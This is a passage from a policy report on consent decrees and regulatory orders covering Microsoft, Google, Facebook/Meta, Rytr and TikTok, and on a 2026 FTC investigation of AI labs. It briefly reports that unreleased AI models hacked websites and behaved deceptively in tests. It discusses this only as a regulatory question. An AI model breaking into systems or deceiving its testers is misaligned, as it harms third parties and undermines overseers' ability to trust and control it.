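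In October 1997 the Justice Department asked the court to hold Microsoft in contempt and fine it $1 million a day. It argued that the browser was a separate product, because Microsoft promoted it separately and offered a version for Apple's computers. Microsoft replied that the browser was part of Windows because it had designed Windows that way. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found the decree too unclear to justify holding Microsoft in contempt, but he ordered the company to offer Windows without the browser until he made a final decision. Microsoft then gave computer makers a choice between an outdated version of Windows and one that did not work.

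The D.C. Circuit overturned Jackson's order in June 1998. The court doubted that judges should second-guess software design. It read "integrated" to cover any combination with a plausible advantage over what buyers could get by joining the pieces themselves, a test almost any new feature would pass.

The drafters had written the exception for one product without saying how it applied to the next. Courts punish contempt only when an order clearly forbids the conduct, so the ambiguity helped Microsoft, which kept winning browser users during the eight months of litigation. The decree needed a test for when two programs count as one product, and someone with the authority to apply it quickly. An AI company that builds search, shopping or a companion character into its chatbot could raise the same dispute.

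### From the break-up order to a settlement

By the time the Justice Department lost that appeal, it had filed a second and much larger case, joined by 20 states and the District of Columbia. The case accused Microsoft of illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. Developers wrote programs for Windows because most people used it, and people used it because most programs ran on it. Netscape's browser and Sun's programming language Java threatened this cycle, because developers could use them to write programs that ran on any operating system.

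After a long trial, Jackson ruled for the government, and in June 2000 he ordered Microsoft to split in two. One company would have sold operating systems, and the other would have taken everything else, including Office and the browser.

In June 2001 the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the core of the case in *United States v. Microsoft* (253 F.3d 34). Microsoft had broken the law by, among other things, making exclusive deals with internet providers, misleading Java developers and stopping computer makers from removing its browser. But the court rejected the claim that Microsoft had tried to monopolise the browser market, and it told the lower court to reconsider the claim that tying the browser to Windows was illegal in itself.

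The court also threw out the break-up, because Jackson had held no hearing on the disputed facts about remedies, had barely explained his choice, and had relied on some findings that no longer stood. It removed him for giving secret interviews to reporters during the case. The court warned that a break-up would require clearer evidence that Microsoft's illegal conduct had caused its lasting dominance.

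The Justice Department, now under a new administration, stopped seeking to break up Microsoft in September 2001. The new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, pushed the parties to negotiate, and in November Microsoft settled with the department and nine states. Nine other states and the District of Columbia refused to sign.

The settlement received far more scrutiny than most antitrust decrees. Members of the public sent more than 30,000 comments, and the court held 32 days of hearings on the stronger terms the holdouts wanted. In November 2002 Kollar-Kotelly approved the settlement with small changes, including one that let her enforce it on her own initiative. She gave the holdouts a separate judgment with nearly identical conduct rules.

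Massachusetts pursued its appeal alone. It wanted Microsoft to separate the browser's code from Windows, publish that code for anyone to use and disclose more technical information. The D.C. Circuit rejected these demands in 2004. The same court had held in 2001 that mixing the browser's code with Windows's was illegal, because it discouraged computer makers from installing a second browser. In 2004 it accepted that letting computer makers hide Microsoft's browser dealt with that harm, and that removing the code might break other companies' programs. It also rejected a challenge to the settlement by two trade associations. The decree does well on legitimacy because its opponents presented their own evidence and had an appeals court review the result. The new cigarette manufacturers affected by the 1998 tobacco settlement could do this only by starting separate lawsuits.

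### What Microsoft had to do

Most of the 2002 judgment protected computer makers. Microsoft could not retaliate against a maker that promoted rival software, and it had to license Windows to the 20 largest makers on uniform, published terms. Makers could install competing browsers, media players and messaging programs, put those programs' icons on the desktop and hide Microsoft's. Users could choose a competitor's program as their default. Microsoft could not pay other companies to favour its software exclusively.

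Microsoft also had to publish the interfaces that its own browser and similar programs used to work with Windows, so that competitors' programs could work equally well. It had to license its communications protocols as well, which are the rules by which a Windows computer exchanges data with a server. In theory, competitors could then make their servers work with office computers as smoothly as Microsoft's did.

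The judgment did not break up Microsoft, which could keep adding features to Windows and mixing their code with the operating system's. It did not regulate prices or award damages, and it could not revive Netscape, which had already lost the browser market. It was to last five years, and the court could extend it once, by up to two years, if Microsoft committed serious and repeated violations.

### The technical committee and the protocol manuals

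The settling parties knew that government lawyers could not inspect Windows on their own, so they created a technical committee of three software experts to monitor compliance. The enforcers chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two picked the third. Microsoft paid for the committee, gave it an office at company headquarters, and let it read source code, interview employees and hire engineers.

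The committee worked in private. Its members could not comment publicly or testify in court, and their findings could not be used as evidence against Microsoft. This secrecy probably made engineers more willing to talk to them, but outsiders had to rely on the short status reports that the parties filed with the judge. If the committee found a violation that Microsoft would not fix, the enforcers had to prove it again with other evidence.

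The committee came to work mostly on the protocols. Microsoft began licensing them in August 2002, but only a handful of companies had signed up by mid-2003. Enforcers objected to the price and complexity of the licences, and Microsoft simplified them. The more serious problem was that the protocol manuals were incomplete and often wrong. The committee had engineers test the manuals by building software from them alone, and it found errors faster than Microsoft could correct them. In 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite the manuals from scratch.

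That work could not finish before the judgment expired in November 2007, so Microsoft accepted a two-year extension of the protocol terms. Several states then asked the judge to extend everything else to 2012, against the Justice Department's advice. In January 2008 she extended the remaining terms to November 2009. She applied the flexible *Rufo* test from the Boston jail case and held that the long delay in producing usable manuals was a significant change in circumstances. The enforcers thus prolonged the decree with a test that companies usually hope to use to escape one. In 2009 Microsoft and the enforcers agreed on a last extension, to 12 May 2011.

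The five-year judgment thus lasted eight and a half years, mainly because Microsoft was late in meeting one of its obligations. This is a mixed result for durability. The terms stayed in force and Microsoft eventually did what it had promised, but the market for office servers had changed by then.

The US court never fined Microsoft for the delay, but in a separate case the European Commission had ordered the company in 2004 to disclose similar information. The Commission fined it €280.5 million in 2006 and €899 million in 2008 for failing to do so properly, though a court later reduced the second fine. Samba, an open-source server program that badly needed the protocols, obtained them through the European case in December 2007. Two months later, Microsoft published more than 30,000 pages of documentation for free.

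### Did the decree open the market?

When the judgment expired in 2011, the Justice Department said the judgment had ended the conduct behind the lawsuit and helped create the conditions in which cloud services and mobile devices could challenge Windows. The economist Carl Shapiro, who had testified for the holdout states, had argued in his 2009 article *Microsoft: A Remedial Failure* that the remedy had not restored the competition Microsoft destroyed or made it easier to challenge Windows. Windows still ran on about nine in ten personal computers in 2011.

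The protocol programme has few defenders. William Page and Seldon Childers, in *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy* (2007), described it as an expensive engineering project with little sign that it had helped competition. The cloud services that later challenged Microsoft's servers mostly reached customers through web browsers, so they did not need the protocols.

A better case for the judgment rests on browsers and search. Internet Explorer had about 95% of browser use in the early 2000s and roughly half by 2011, as users moved to Mozilla's Firefox and then Google's Chrome. Computer makers were free to install competing software, and in 2006 Google made a deal to put its programs on Dell's machines. In 2007 Google complained that Windows Vista favoured Microsoft's tool for searching a user's own files. Enforcers took up the complaint under the judgment, and Microsoft agreed to let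 users choose a different tool.

But Firefox grew from code that Netscape had released in 1998, before the judgment, and Apple's and Google's phones never depended on Windows. The threat of further litigation may have mattered more than any particular clause. Microsoft paid large sums to settle private suits by AOL (which had bought Netscape), Sun, Novell and RealNetworks, and it faced new European cases throughout the decade. This gave it good reason not to sabotage Google's website or block its search engine in Internet Explorer, even if no term of the judgment clearly forbade it. Bill Gates said in 2019 that the antitrust fight had distracted him from Microsoft's phone software, and that the company lost the market to Google's Android as a result. He had an obvious interest in that explanation, and nobody can know what would have happened if the government had never sued.

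Most likely, the judgment kept computer makers available to rivals as a distribution route, years of legal pressure made Microsoft more cautious, and new technology caused most of the remaining change. An AI agreement could similarly lead a company to avoid conduct that the text does not mention, because enforcers are already watching. That caution is hard to measure and may disappear when the supervision ends.

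### The Google search judgment

The US District Court for the District of Columbia has since extended the Microsoft model to AI in *United States v. Google*, a case about internet search. The Justice Department and groups of states sued Google in 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results. A year later he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying to be the default search engine, and instead ordered conduct rules. In explaining those rules, he relied on the 2001 appeals court decision in the Microsoft case for the standard a remedy must meet.

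The court imposed this judgment on Google after litigation rather than approving a settlement, and its terms regulate competition. None of them requires Google to test its Gemini models for dangerous abilities or to delay a release. The terms closest to safety regulation protect the privacy of people whose search data Google must share and exclude recipients that pose a national-security risk.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) covers AI because Google could have used the same tactics to win the market for chatbots. Google may not require phone makers to install Gemini to get the Google Play app store, and it may not pay phone makers or wireless carriers to refuse rival AI products. It may still pay for Gemini or its search engine to be preinstalled or set as a default, but those agreements can last no more than one year. Browser makers and Apple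 must remain free to promote competitors. A rival such as OpenAI can therefore compete for these positions every year, if it can afford to outbid Google.

Mehta defined the regulated AI products by what they do. A "GenAI Product" uses generative AI, and one of its main functions is answering questions on a wide variety of topics. This definition is more durable than "integrated products" or the tobacco settlement's definition of a cigarette, because it would still cover a new version of Gemini with a different name or design. It probably excludes tools built only to generate images.

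Google must also give competitors, at marginal cost, parts of its web index, including each page's address, the date Google last visited it and its spam score. It must share the user data behind two of its systems for ranking results, and do so at least twice. Competitors may use the data to run a search engine or an AI product, but Google does not have to hand over its algorithms or its trained language models.

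Competitors can also buy Google's search results for five years. In the first year they may use these results for up to 40% of their American queries, and the limit then falls so that they have to build their own systems. To qualify, a company must show a plan to invest in search, meet data-security standards and submit to audits.

Mehta also copied the technical committee, but enlarged it and changed one of its most important limits. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026) explains that duties to share data and license technology need expert monitoring to work.

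| | Microsoft, 2002 | Google, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Consent decree | Litigated judgment |
| Members | Three | Five |
| Who chooses them | Enforcers one, Microsoft one, those two the third | Justice Department one, a group of states one, Google one; a majority of those three picks the others |
| Expertise | Software | Software, AI, search, economics, behavioural science, privacy and security |
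| Reports to enforcers | Every six months | Every three months for three years, then every six |
| Findings as evidence against the company | Not allowed | Allowed in enforcement proceedings |
| Planned length | Five years, plus up to two for serious violations | Six years, and at least four more if a court grants them for violations |

Google pays for the committee, which can examine its source code and algorithms. Its members still may not speak publicly about their work.

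### Compliance and the appeal in late 2026

The rules on contracts took effect on 3 February 2026, and Google told the enforcers that month that it had taken every step they required. Progress on the data-sharing terms has been much slower. According to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), the first three committee members could not fully begin work until 30 March because the parties spent months negotiating the members' terms of service. The enforcers rejected Google's first candidate for compliance officer. On 2 April they asked Google for an interview with someone who knew its security standards, and a month later Google had still not given them a name.

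Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly* reports that Mehta completed the committee in May. Its chair, Tammy Savage, is a former Microsoft executive, and the other members include two economists, from Cornell and Yale. Google wanted to see what its would-be competitors told the committee. The search company DuckDuckGo objected that this would expose its business plans, and Mehta sided largely with the enforcers, according to the case timeline in Law360's *United States of America et al v. Google LLC*. A status report by the US Department of Justice (2026) shows that in August the parties were still discussing who would protect the committee's staff from lawsuits.

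In the spring, the enforcers expected competitors to receive data no earlier than late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027. Mehta had allowed about a year for setting up the committee, but the six-year term is already running. The dispute has since turned to what the judgment means, and in autumn 2026 Google told the court that the enforcers' proposed measures went beyond what the judge had intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Microsoft's protocol duty also took years to come into use after the order, although Microsoft had consented to it.

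Google has not consented, and it appealed in January 2026. The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026) reports that Google offered to obey everything except the duties to share data and supply search results and advertisements. Google argued that if it later won, it could never recover trade secrets already disclosed to companies such as OpenAI. Mehta refused in May to pause those duties because they were still months from taking effect, but he required 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access so that Google can ask again for a pause.

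The AI terms may be the part of the judgment most vulnerable on appeal. The Washington Legal Foundation, which favours limited regulation of business, told the D.C. Circuit that the order reaches AI markets that were never part of the trial (WLF, *United States v. Google LLC*, 2026). That objection would have been much weaker if Google had agreed to the same terms in a consent decree, because the rule from the Cleveland firefighters' case lets parties agree to more than a court could order after a trial. Without such an agreement, Mehta has to justify each AI term as a remedy for the violations he found in search.

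Other critics think he ordered too little. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) complains that judges in the search and advertising cases found that Google broke the law, then left it with its "dangerous competitive weapons". Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government. *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, published by Tech Policy Press, is more hopeful but still suggests more frequent data disclosures and tighter limits on payments for exclusive placement.

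The Justice Department and the states have also appealed. They want the D.C. Circuit to consider banning payments for default placement. Without a ban, the states argue, Google could "buy tomorrow's defaults" with the proceeds of past violations (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Both sides asked the court to hear the case as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). The court had not set a date by 21 October, when the department filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026).

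## Do FTC consent orders hold companies to their promises?

The Microsoft and Google judgments came from federal courts, but an FTC consent order does not need a judge. Google, Facebook, Twitter and Uber have all accepted such orders. If the FTC's 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic ends in a settlement, it is likely to be a consent order too.

### From investigation to order

The FTC's power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Most privacy cases rely on deception, because the agency can check a company's conduct against the promises in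 its published privacy policy.

An investigation usually begins in private. FTC staff send civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas for documents or testimony. If a company refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. If staff conclude that the company broke the law, they draft a complaint and a proposed order and negotiate both with the company's lawyers. A company that settles normally admits nothing and gives up its right to appeal.

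The commissioners then vote on the settlement. They need only "reason to believe" that the company broke the law, so the FTC doesn't have to prove its allegations. If a majority accepts the settlement, the FTC publishes it, takes comments for 30 days and then decides whether to make the order final. A company that won't settle faces a trial before the agency's own administrative judge or in federal court.

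A typical privacy order bans false statements about how the company handles data and requires a documented privacy programme. Every two years, an outside assessor hired and paid by the company reports on that programme. The order's terms can go beyond the conduct in the complaint if they are reasonably related to it. The order usually lasts 20 years, and that period restarts if the government sues the company for violating the order.

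The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception unless the company also broke a more specific rule or statute. Once a company is under an order, each violation can cost it up to $53,088 at 2025 rates, and each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation. In a large case, this maximum is a poor guide to what the company will pay. Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal involved data on up to 87 million people. If a court had counted one violation per person at the 2019 rate of $42,530, the maximum would have been about $3.7 trillion. Facebook and the FTC negotiated a $5 billion penalty.

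Large technology companies can at least pay what they owe, unlike many other FTC defendants. Only about a quarter of the agency's judgments and settlements over a decade led to full payment, according to Tushnet's (2016) review of a book on the FTC by the privacy scholar Chris Hoofnagle. Many of the defendants were fraudsters who had spent or hidden the money.

### A common law of privacy?

Companies also study orders against other companies. In 2014, Solove and Hartzog's *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* argued that FTC settlements had come to work like common law, the rules that judges build up case by case. The agency had been enforcing privacy policies since the late 1990s, and although courts had decided almost none of its cases, businesses used the settlements as a guide to what they had to do. This made the FTC the most influential privacy regulator in the United States.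 Solove and Hartzog also saw the agency moving from enforcing each company's promises towards standards that applied regardless of what a company had promised.

The main objection is that a settlement decides no question of law. In a litigated case, a judge hears both sides and gives reasons, and a higher court can correct mistakes. A company may sign an FTC order because a trial would cost more, even if the agency's legal theory is weak. In *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2014), Rybnicek and Wright, who was then an FTC commissioner, argued that the case-by-case method had failed to define another part of Section 5, the ban on unfair methods of competition. They wanted formal guidelines instead. The Mercatus Center's *Informational Injury in FTC Privacy and Data Security Cases* is more favorable to the common-law ideal but urges the FTC to follow it more closely.

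The FTC Act supports the critics. The agency can seek penalties from a company that knowingly does what an earlier order against someone else found illegal, but Congress excluded consent orders from this power. In 2015 a federal appeals court hearing a data-security case against the hotel company Wyndham agreed that consent orders were of little use for determining what the law required, but thought the FTC's published complaints could still give companies some warning.

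Solove and Hartzog were probably right about the way cautious companies behave. But an order against one AI lab would be only advice to the others, and a lab that ignored it would face no legal consequences until the FTC brought a case against it.

### Facebook's first order and Cambridge Analytica

Facebook has been under an FTC order since 2012, longer than almost any other large technology company. The agency had accused it of disregarding users' privacy settings when it shared their data with outside companies. The order required a privacy programme, certain disclosures to users and an independent auditor, according to the D.C. Circuit in *United States v. Facebook, Inc* (2025).

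In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz, and Facebook had let the quiz collect data about their friends as well. Facebook had known about the transfer to Cambridge Analytica since December 2015. Yet PricewaterhouseCoopers, the assessor monitoring Facebook under the consent order, failed to report it and told the FTC in 2017 that the company's privacy controls were working effectively.

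The FTC concluded that Facebook had broken the 2012 order and referred the case to the Justice Department. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about a month's revenue, and to accept a much stricter order. The FTC could not have imposed such a penalty for ordinary deception without the 2012 order, so it had some value even though Facebook broke it.

The new order changed how Facebook was run. An independent committee of the board now oversees privacy, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive and controlling shareholder, cannot remove its members on his own. He must regularly certify that the company is complying and can face personal penalties for a false certification. Facebook must review each new or modified product for privacy risks before launch, and tell the FTC within 30 days about any incident involving the data of 500 or more users. A case about misleading users thus changed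 the powers of a board and a chief executive, and people might want a settlement with an AI lab to do the same.

Two of the five commissioners voted against the FTC's settlement with Facebook. They thought it did too little to change a business that profited from collecting data, and they objected to the broad release it gave Facebook and its executives from past claims. *The FTC Can Rise to the Privacy Challenge* (Hoofnagle, Hartzog and Solove, 2019) describes a divided reaction outside the agency too. Some people who had doubted the FTC praised the deal, while others thought the penalty was trivial next to Facebook's profits.

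The penalty needed a court's approval. Judge Timothy Kelly gave it in April 2020, although several outside groups had told him the settlement was too lenient. He called the alleged misconduct "stunning" and questioned whether American privacy law was adequate, but he thought fixing the law was mainly up to Congress. His job was to decide whether the settlement was fair, reasonable and in the public interest, and he owed the government deference on how to enforce the law. He found Facebook's duties precise, with defined terms and deadlines, and held that they went "far enough". He also warned that he could impose a harsher penalty if Facebook broke the law or the order again.

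### The attempt to tighten the order

In May 2023 the FTC proposed to rewrite the order. The changes would have barred Facebook, by then called Meta, from profiting from data about users under 18, for example by using it to target advertisements. They would also have barred it from launching new products until its assessor confirmed that the privacy programme had no weaknesses. MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data* reports that the new assessor had found "several gaps and weaknesses". That the assessor reported problems was an improvement on 2017. The FTC also complained that coding errors in Messenger Kids, a chat app for children, had let children talk to people their parents had not approved. According to The Record, it also accused Meta of misstating how much private data it gave app developers.

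Meta's defence relied on how the lawyers had arranged the 2020 settlement. The court's five-page order required Facebook to pay the penalty and consent to a new FTC order. The lawyers had attached that FTC order, which contained nearly all the privacy terms, to the court's order. The FTC argued that the attachment was the agency's own order, which the FTC Act let it change. Meta argued that the attachment was part of the court's judgment, so only the judge could change it.

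Kelly sided with the FTC in November 2023, holding that he had no jurisdiction over the attachment. Meta then filed a separate suit claiming that the FTC's procedure was unconstitutional. Judge Randolph Moss refused to block the agency in March 2024. A D.C. Circuit panel also refused, finding that Meta had not shown it was likely to win its appeal. In January 2025 the commissioners decided that they had the power to modify consent orders, in the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025). Meta's suit has been on hold since June 2025, according to Law360's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission et al*.

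In May 2025 the D.C. Circuit reversed Kelly's 2023 ruling. Under *Kokkonen*, the outcome depended on whether the attachment was part of the court's order. The wording of the 2020 documents supported either reading, but Kelly's opinion approving the settlement had treated the whole package as a single court order, so the appeals court did the same. It left Kelly to decide whether the FTC could still make changes of its own.

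He had not done so by mid-November 2026. Meta argues that the agency cannot modify a federal court's final judgment. According to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026), the government replies that Meta settled knowing that the FTC Act lets the Commission change its own orders, subject to later review by an appeals court. At a hearing on 12 November, Meta's lawyer told Kelly that his court had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

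If Meta wins, the government would probably have to meet something like the *Rufo* test, which requires a significant change in circumstances. The FTC Act sets a lower standard by letting the commissioners modify an order whenever they believe the public interest requires it. Either way, Meta has already kept the restrictions from taking effect for three and a half years. The 2020 order remains in force, but the agency has not been able to adapt it to the problems its assessor found.

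### Google's quicker, smaller penalty

Google broke its first FTC privacy order sooner than Facebook broke its own. In 2010 Google built a social network called Buzz into Gmail, and the FTC accused it of using Gmail customers' information in ways its privacy policy had ruled out. Google settled in 2011, accepting the first FTC order that required a company to run a comprehensive privacy programme.

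At about the same time, Google was bypassing the default settings in Apple's Safari browser while telling users that those settings would protect them from its advertising cookies, the small files that track people between websites. In August 2012 it agreed to pay $22.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. The payment was then a record for violating an FTC order, but Google earned that much in less than half a day.

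The case moved quickly because the order banned false statements about users' control over their data, and Google had published a false statement. It is much harder to prove that a company's privacy programme is inadequate, especially when its assessor has approved it. An order against an AI lab would probably likewise ban false safety claims and require the lab to manage risks well. The FTC could enforce the ban fairly easily, but enforcing the risk management requirement would depend on how much the assessor found and reported.

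### The Rytr order

Meta and Google at least remained under their orders, but Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing assistant, was released from its order after about a year.

Rytr's service included a tool for writing reviews and testimonials. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the tool was likely useful only for producing fake reviews, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Rytr settled and agreed never to offer a review-writing service again. The commissioners made the order final on 16 December 2024 by three votes to two.

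The next month, the presidency changed hands and Andrew Ferguson, one of the two dissenters, became chairman. In March President Trump dismissed the two remaining commissioners who had voted for the order. In July the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The agency also had to review investigations begun under President Biden for the same problem, according to Reed Smith, another law firm. On 22 December 2025 the two commissioners then in office, Ferguson and Mark Meador, voted to cancel the Rytr order. This was the first FTC action to carry out the plan, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

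The commissioners gave a legal reason and a policy reason in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. The legal reason was that the 2024 complaint had not described a violation of Section 5. A company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive, and the commissioners listed three situations in which the courts or the FTC had accepted that theory, none of which matched the complaint:

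- The company supplies deceptive marketing material for others to use.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.

Rytr's tool could also draft an honest review, and the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false one. The commissioners found the unfairness claim just as weak, because the complaint had not shown that the tool was likely to injure consumers or weighed that harm against the tool's benefits.

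This argument has some force. A user who generates thousands of reviews is suspicious, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew how the reviews were used. Ferguson had warned in 2024 that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and printers. The FTC's earlier majority thought a tool for mass-producing detailed, genuine-sounding reviews was different because it had almost no legitimate use. No court decided between these views because Rytr settled.

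The policy reason was that the order burdened a young industry. The commissioners tied this to the legal reason, arguing that an order with no violation behind it could not protect anyone and so could only do harm. They did not claim that the FTC may cancel a valid order just because an AI company finds it costly. They also said the agency would keep pursuing companies that deceive people about what their AI can do, and cited its order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". Orders based on plain deception therefore look safer from cancellation than orders based on how customers might misuse a product.

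Rytr's case is still the strongest evidence against the durability of FTC orders. The commissioners disagreed with their predecessors about the law but identified no new facts or statute. They cited a court decision that reopening an order requires no stronger public interest than issuing one. Because Rytr agreed, they could skip the usual notice and 30-day reply period, and no party had a reason to appeal. A separate FTC rule still bans fake reviews, but Rytr can now offer the tool.

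The FTC used the same section of its Act to try to tighten its order against Meta and to lift its order against Rytr. Meta opposed the change and has delayed it for years, while Rytr consented and was released immediately. Companies will nearly always agree to lose an obligation and resist gaining one, so an FTC order that no court has adopted is much easier to weaken than to strengthen.

### When a judge has to agree

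Orders are harder for companies to escape when a court has entered them. In 2019, the company behind Musical.ly, an app that had merged into TikTok the year before, accepted a consent decree over its collection of children's data. The Justice Department later sued TikTok for similar conduct, and they settled in August 2026. TikTok would pay $300 million immediately and another $100 million if a court ended the 2019 decree, according to *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement* (Shepardson, 2026).

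Unlike Rytr's order, TikTok's consent decree needed a judge's approval to end, and Judge George Wu refused in September. He wrote in a tentative ruling that he could not tell whether ending the decree was "suitably tailored to the asserted change in circumstance", which is the *Rufo* test. Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree* reports that both parties wanted to end the decree, but the Justice Department had given him no information about why he should. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reports that he rejected the whole $400 million deal.

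### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC began investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers in summer 2026, and confirmed the investigation on 30 September. Ruberry (2026) points out in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the news came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed safety incidents in the preceding months, some involving unreleased models that hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests.

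On 14 October the agency sent each of the two labs a civil investigative demand more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC can use these to compare what the labs told the public with what they knew. It also plans to question outside organisations, including METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

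The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the same day the company was pitching its share offering to investors. People at other AI companies received similar demands, but the agency did not name them. According to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), Anthropic has told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny and warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The FTC had not announced a complaint against either lab by early December.

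Facebook's 2020 order is the obvious template for any consent order that ends the investigation. A lab could agree to stop making misleading safety claims, report incidents promptly, pay for outside assessments and give a board committee control over safety. It could also agree to review each new model before release, much as Facebook must review new products for privacy. In other cases the FTC has made companies delete models built on improperly obtained data.

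Without the lab's agreement, the FTC would need to show a violation of Section 5, and some of the incidents don't fit that law well. A lab that told customers its models were securely contained, while knowing they were not, would have committed ordinary deception. An unreleased model that breaks into someone else's website is a harder case, because the agency would have to treat it as an unfair practice and show substantial injury to consumers, even though the main victim may be another business.

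Ferguson's reasoning in the Rytr case would also make it hard to blame a lab for what customers do with its chatbot. His reasoning would matter less if the lab's model caused the harm during testing, with no customer involved.

An order also has to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to have a reasonable data-security programme, because the order did not explain what would count as reasonable. An order to develop AI "safely" would have the same defect.

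Even a well-drafted order could not bind labs that had not signed it or create a licensing system for new models. How long it lasted would depend partly on whether a court also entered its terms. If only the FTC issued the order, a later majority of commissioners could cancel it with the lab's consent.

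## Can an order specify how an algorithm must behave?

An order about an algorithm can be as vague as the FTC order against LabMD that a court vacated. One way to avoid this is for the parties to agree on a numerical target. The most detailed attempt so far concerns housing advertisements on Meta's Facebook, Instagram and Messenger.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans from their audiences. Facebook restricted advertisers' targeting options in a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights group, but researchers kept finding skewed audiences. Also in 2019, the federal housing department charged the company with violating the Fair Housing Act. On 21 June 2022 the Justice Department filed a complaint and an already negotiated settlement. The court entered the settlement as a final judgment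 six days later, which makes it a consent decree despite its title. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Act, according to the Justice Department's case page for *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*.

### How an audience becomes skewed

A landlord can ask Meta to show an advertisement to every adult in a city and still reach mostly women, or mostly white people. The landlord's settings limit who is eligible to see the advertisement, and Meta's software then selects the viewers from that group.

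Advertisements compete in an automatic auction for each free slot on a user's screen. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Meta scores each advertisement by multiplying the advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will click, or take another action the advertiser wants, and then adding a score for the advertisement's quality.

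Suppose the landlord bids $10 a click and the best competing advertisement scores 10 cents. The software predicts a 1.2% chance that one user will click and a 0.8% chance that another will. Leaving quality aside, the landlord's advertisement scores 12 cents for the first user and 8 cents for the second, so only the first user sees it. A small difference in predictions can therefore shut people out almost completely. The Justice Department alleged that Meta used information related to users' sex and race to make these predictions.

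The settlement required Meta to build what it called the Variance Reduction System. Once a housing advertisement is running, the system periodically compares the people who have seen it with the people who could have. It then raises or lowers the bid for each new user to narrow the difference. A 30% higher bid for the second user in the example would raise the score to 10.4 cents and win the slot. The software that adjusts the bids does not receive any individual's sex or race. It uses a mathematical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the whole audience.

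### The permitted gap

The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defines a housing advertisement's eligible audience as all users who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one advertisement of any type in the previous 30 days. The actual audience is those users to whom Meta shows the housing advertisement at least once.

Each eligible user counts in proportion to the number of advertisements they saw in the 30 days. If 5,000 women saw 120 each and 5,000 men saw 80 each, women make up half the audience but 60% of the baseline. Meta therefore does not have to correct for one group spending more time on its platforms than another.

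The "variance" is the gap between the baseline and the audience that Meta delivered. For each group, the calculation takes the difference between its share of the baseline and its share of the advertisement's impressions, meaning the times that Meta displayed it. It ignores plus and minus signs, adds the differences up and halves the total:

Variance = ½ × Σ |baseline share − delivered share|

The result is the smallest fraction of impressions that Meta would have to move between groups to match the baseline. Statisticians call this the earth mover's distance. In the invented example below, a housing advertisement has received 2,000 impressions.

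| Group | Baseline share | Delivered share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 55% | 62% | 7 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 19% | 1 point |
| African American | 15% | 8% | 7 points |
| Other | 10% | 11% | 1 point |

The differences add up to 16 points, so the variance is 8%, or 160 impressions. This advertisement would fail a 5% limit but pass a 10% limit, even though African American users received little more than half their baseline share. The formula adds up the differences for all groups, so a small group can lose much of its share before the total gets large.

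The two sides agreed that only a certain percentage of housing advertisements had to stay within each limit. The Justice Department (2023) reported these "coverage" targets to the court on 9 January. The table shows the targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, which the department described as the vast majority, and the results for one later period.

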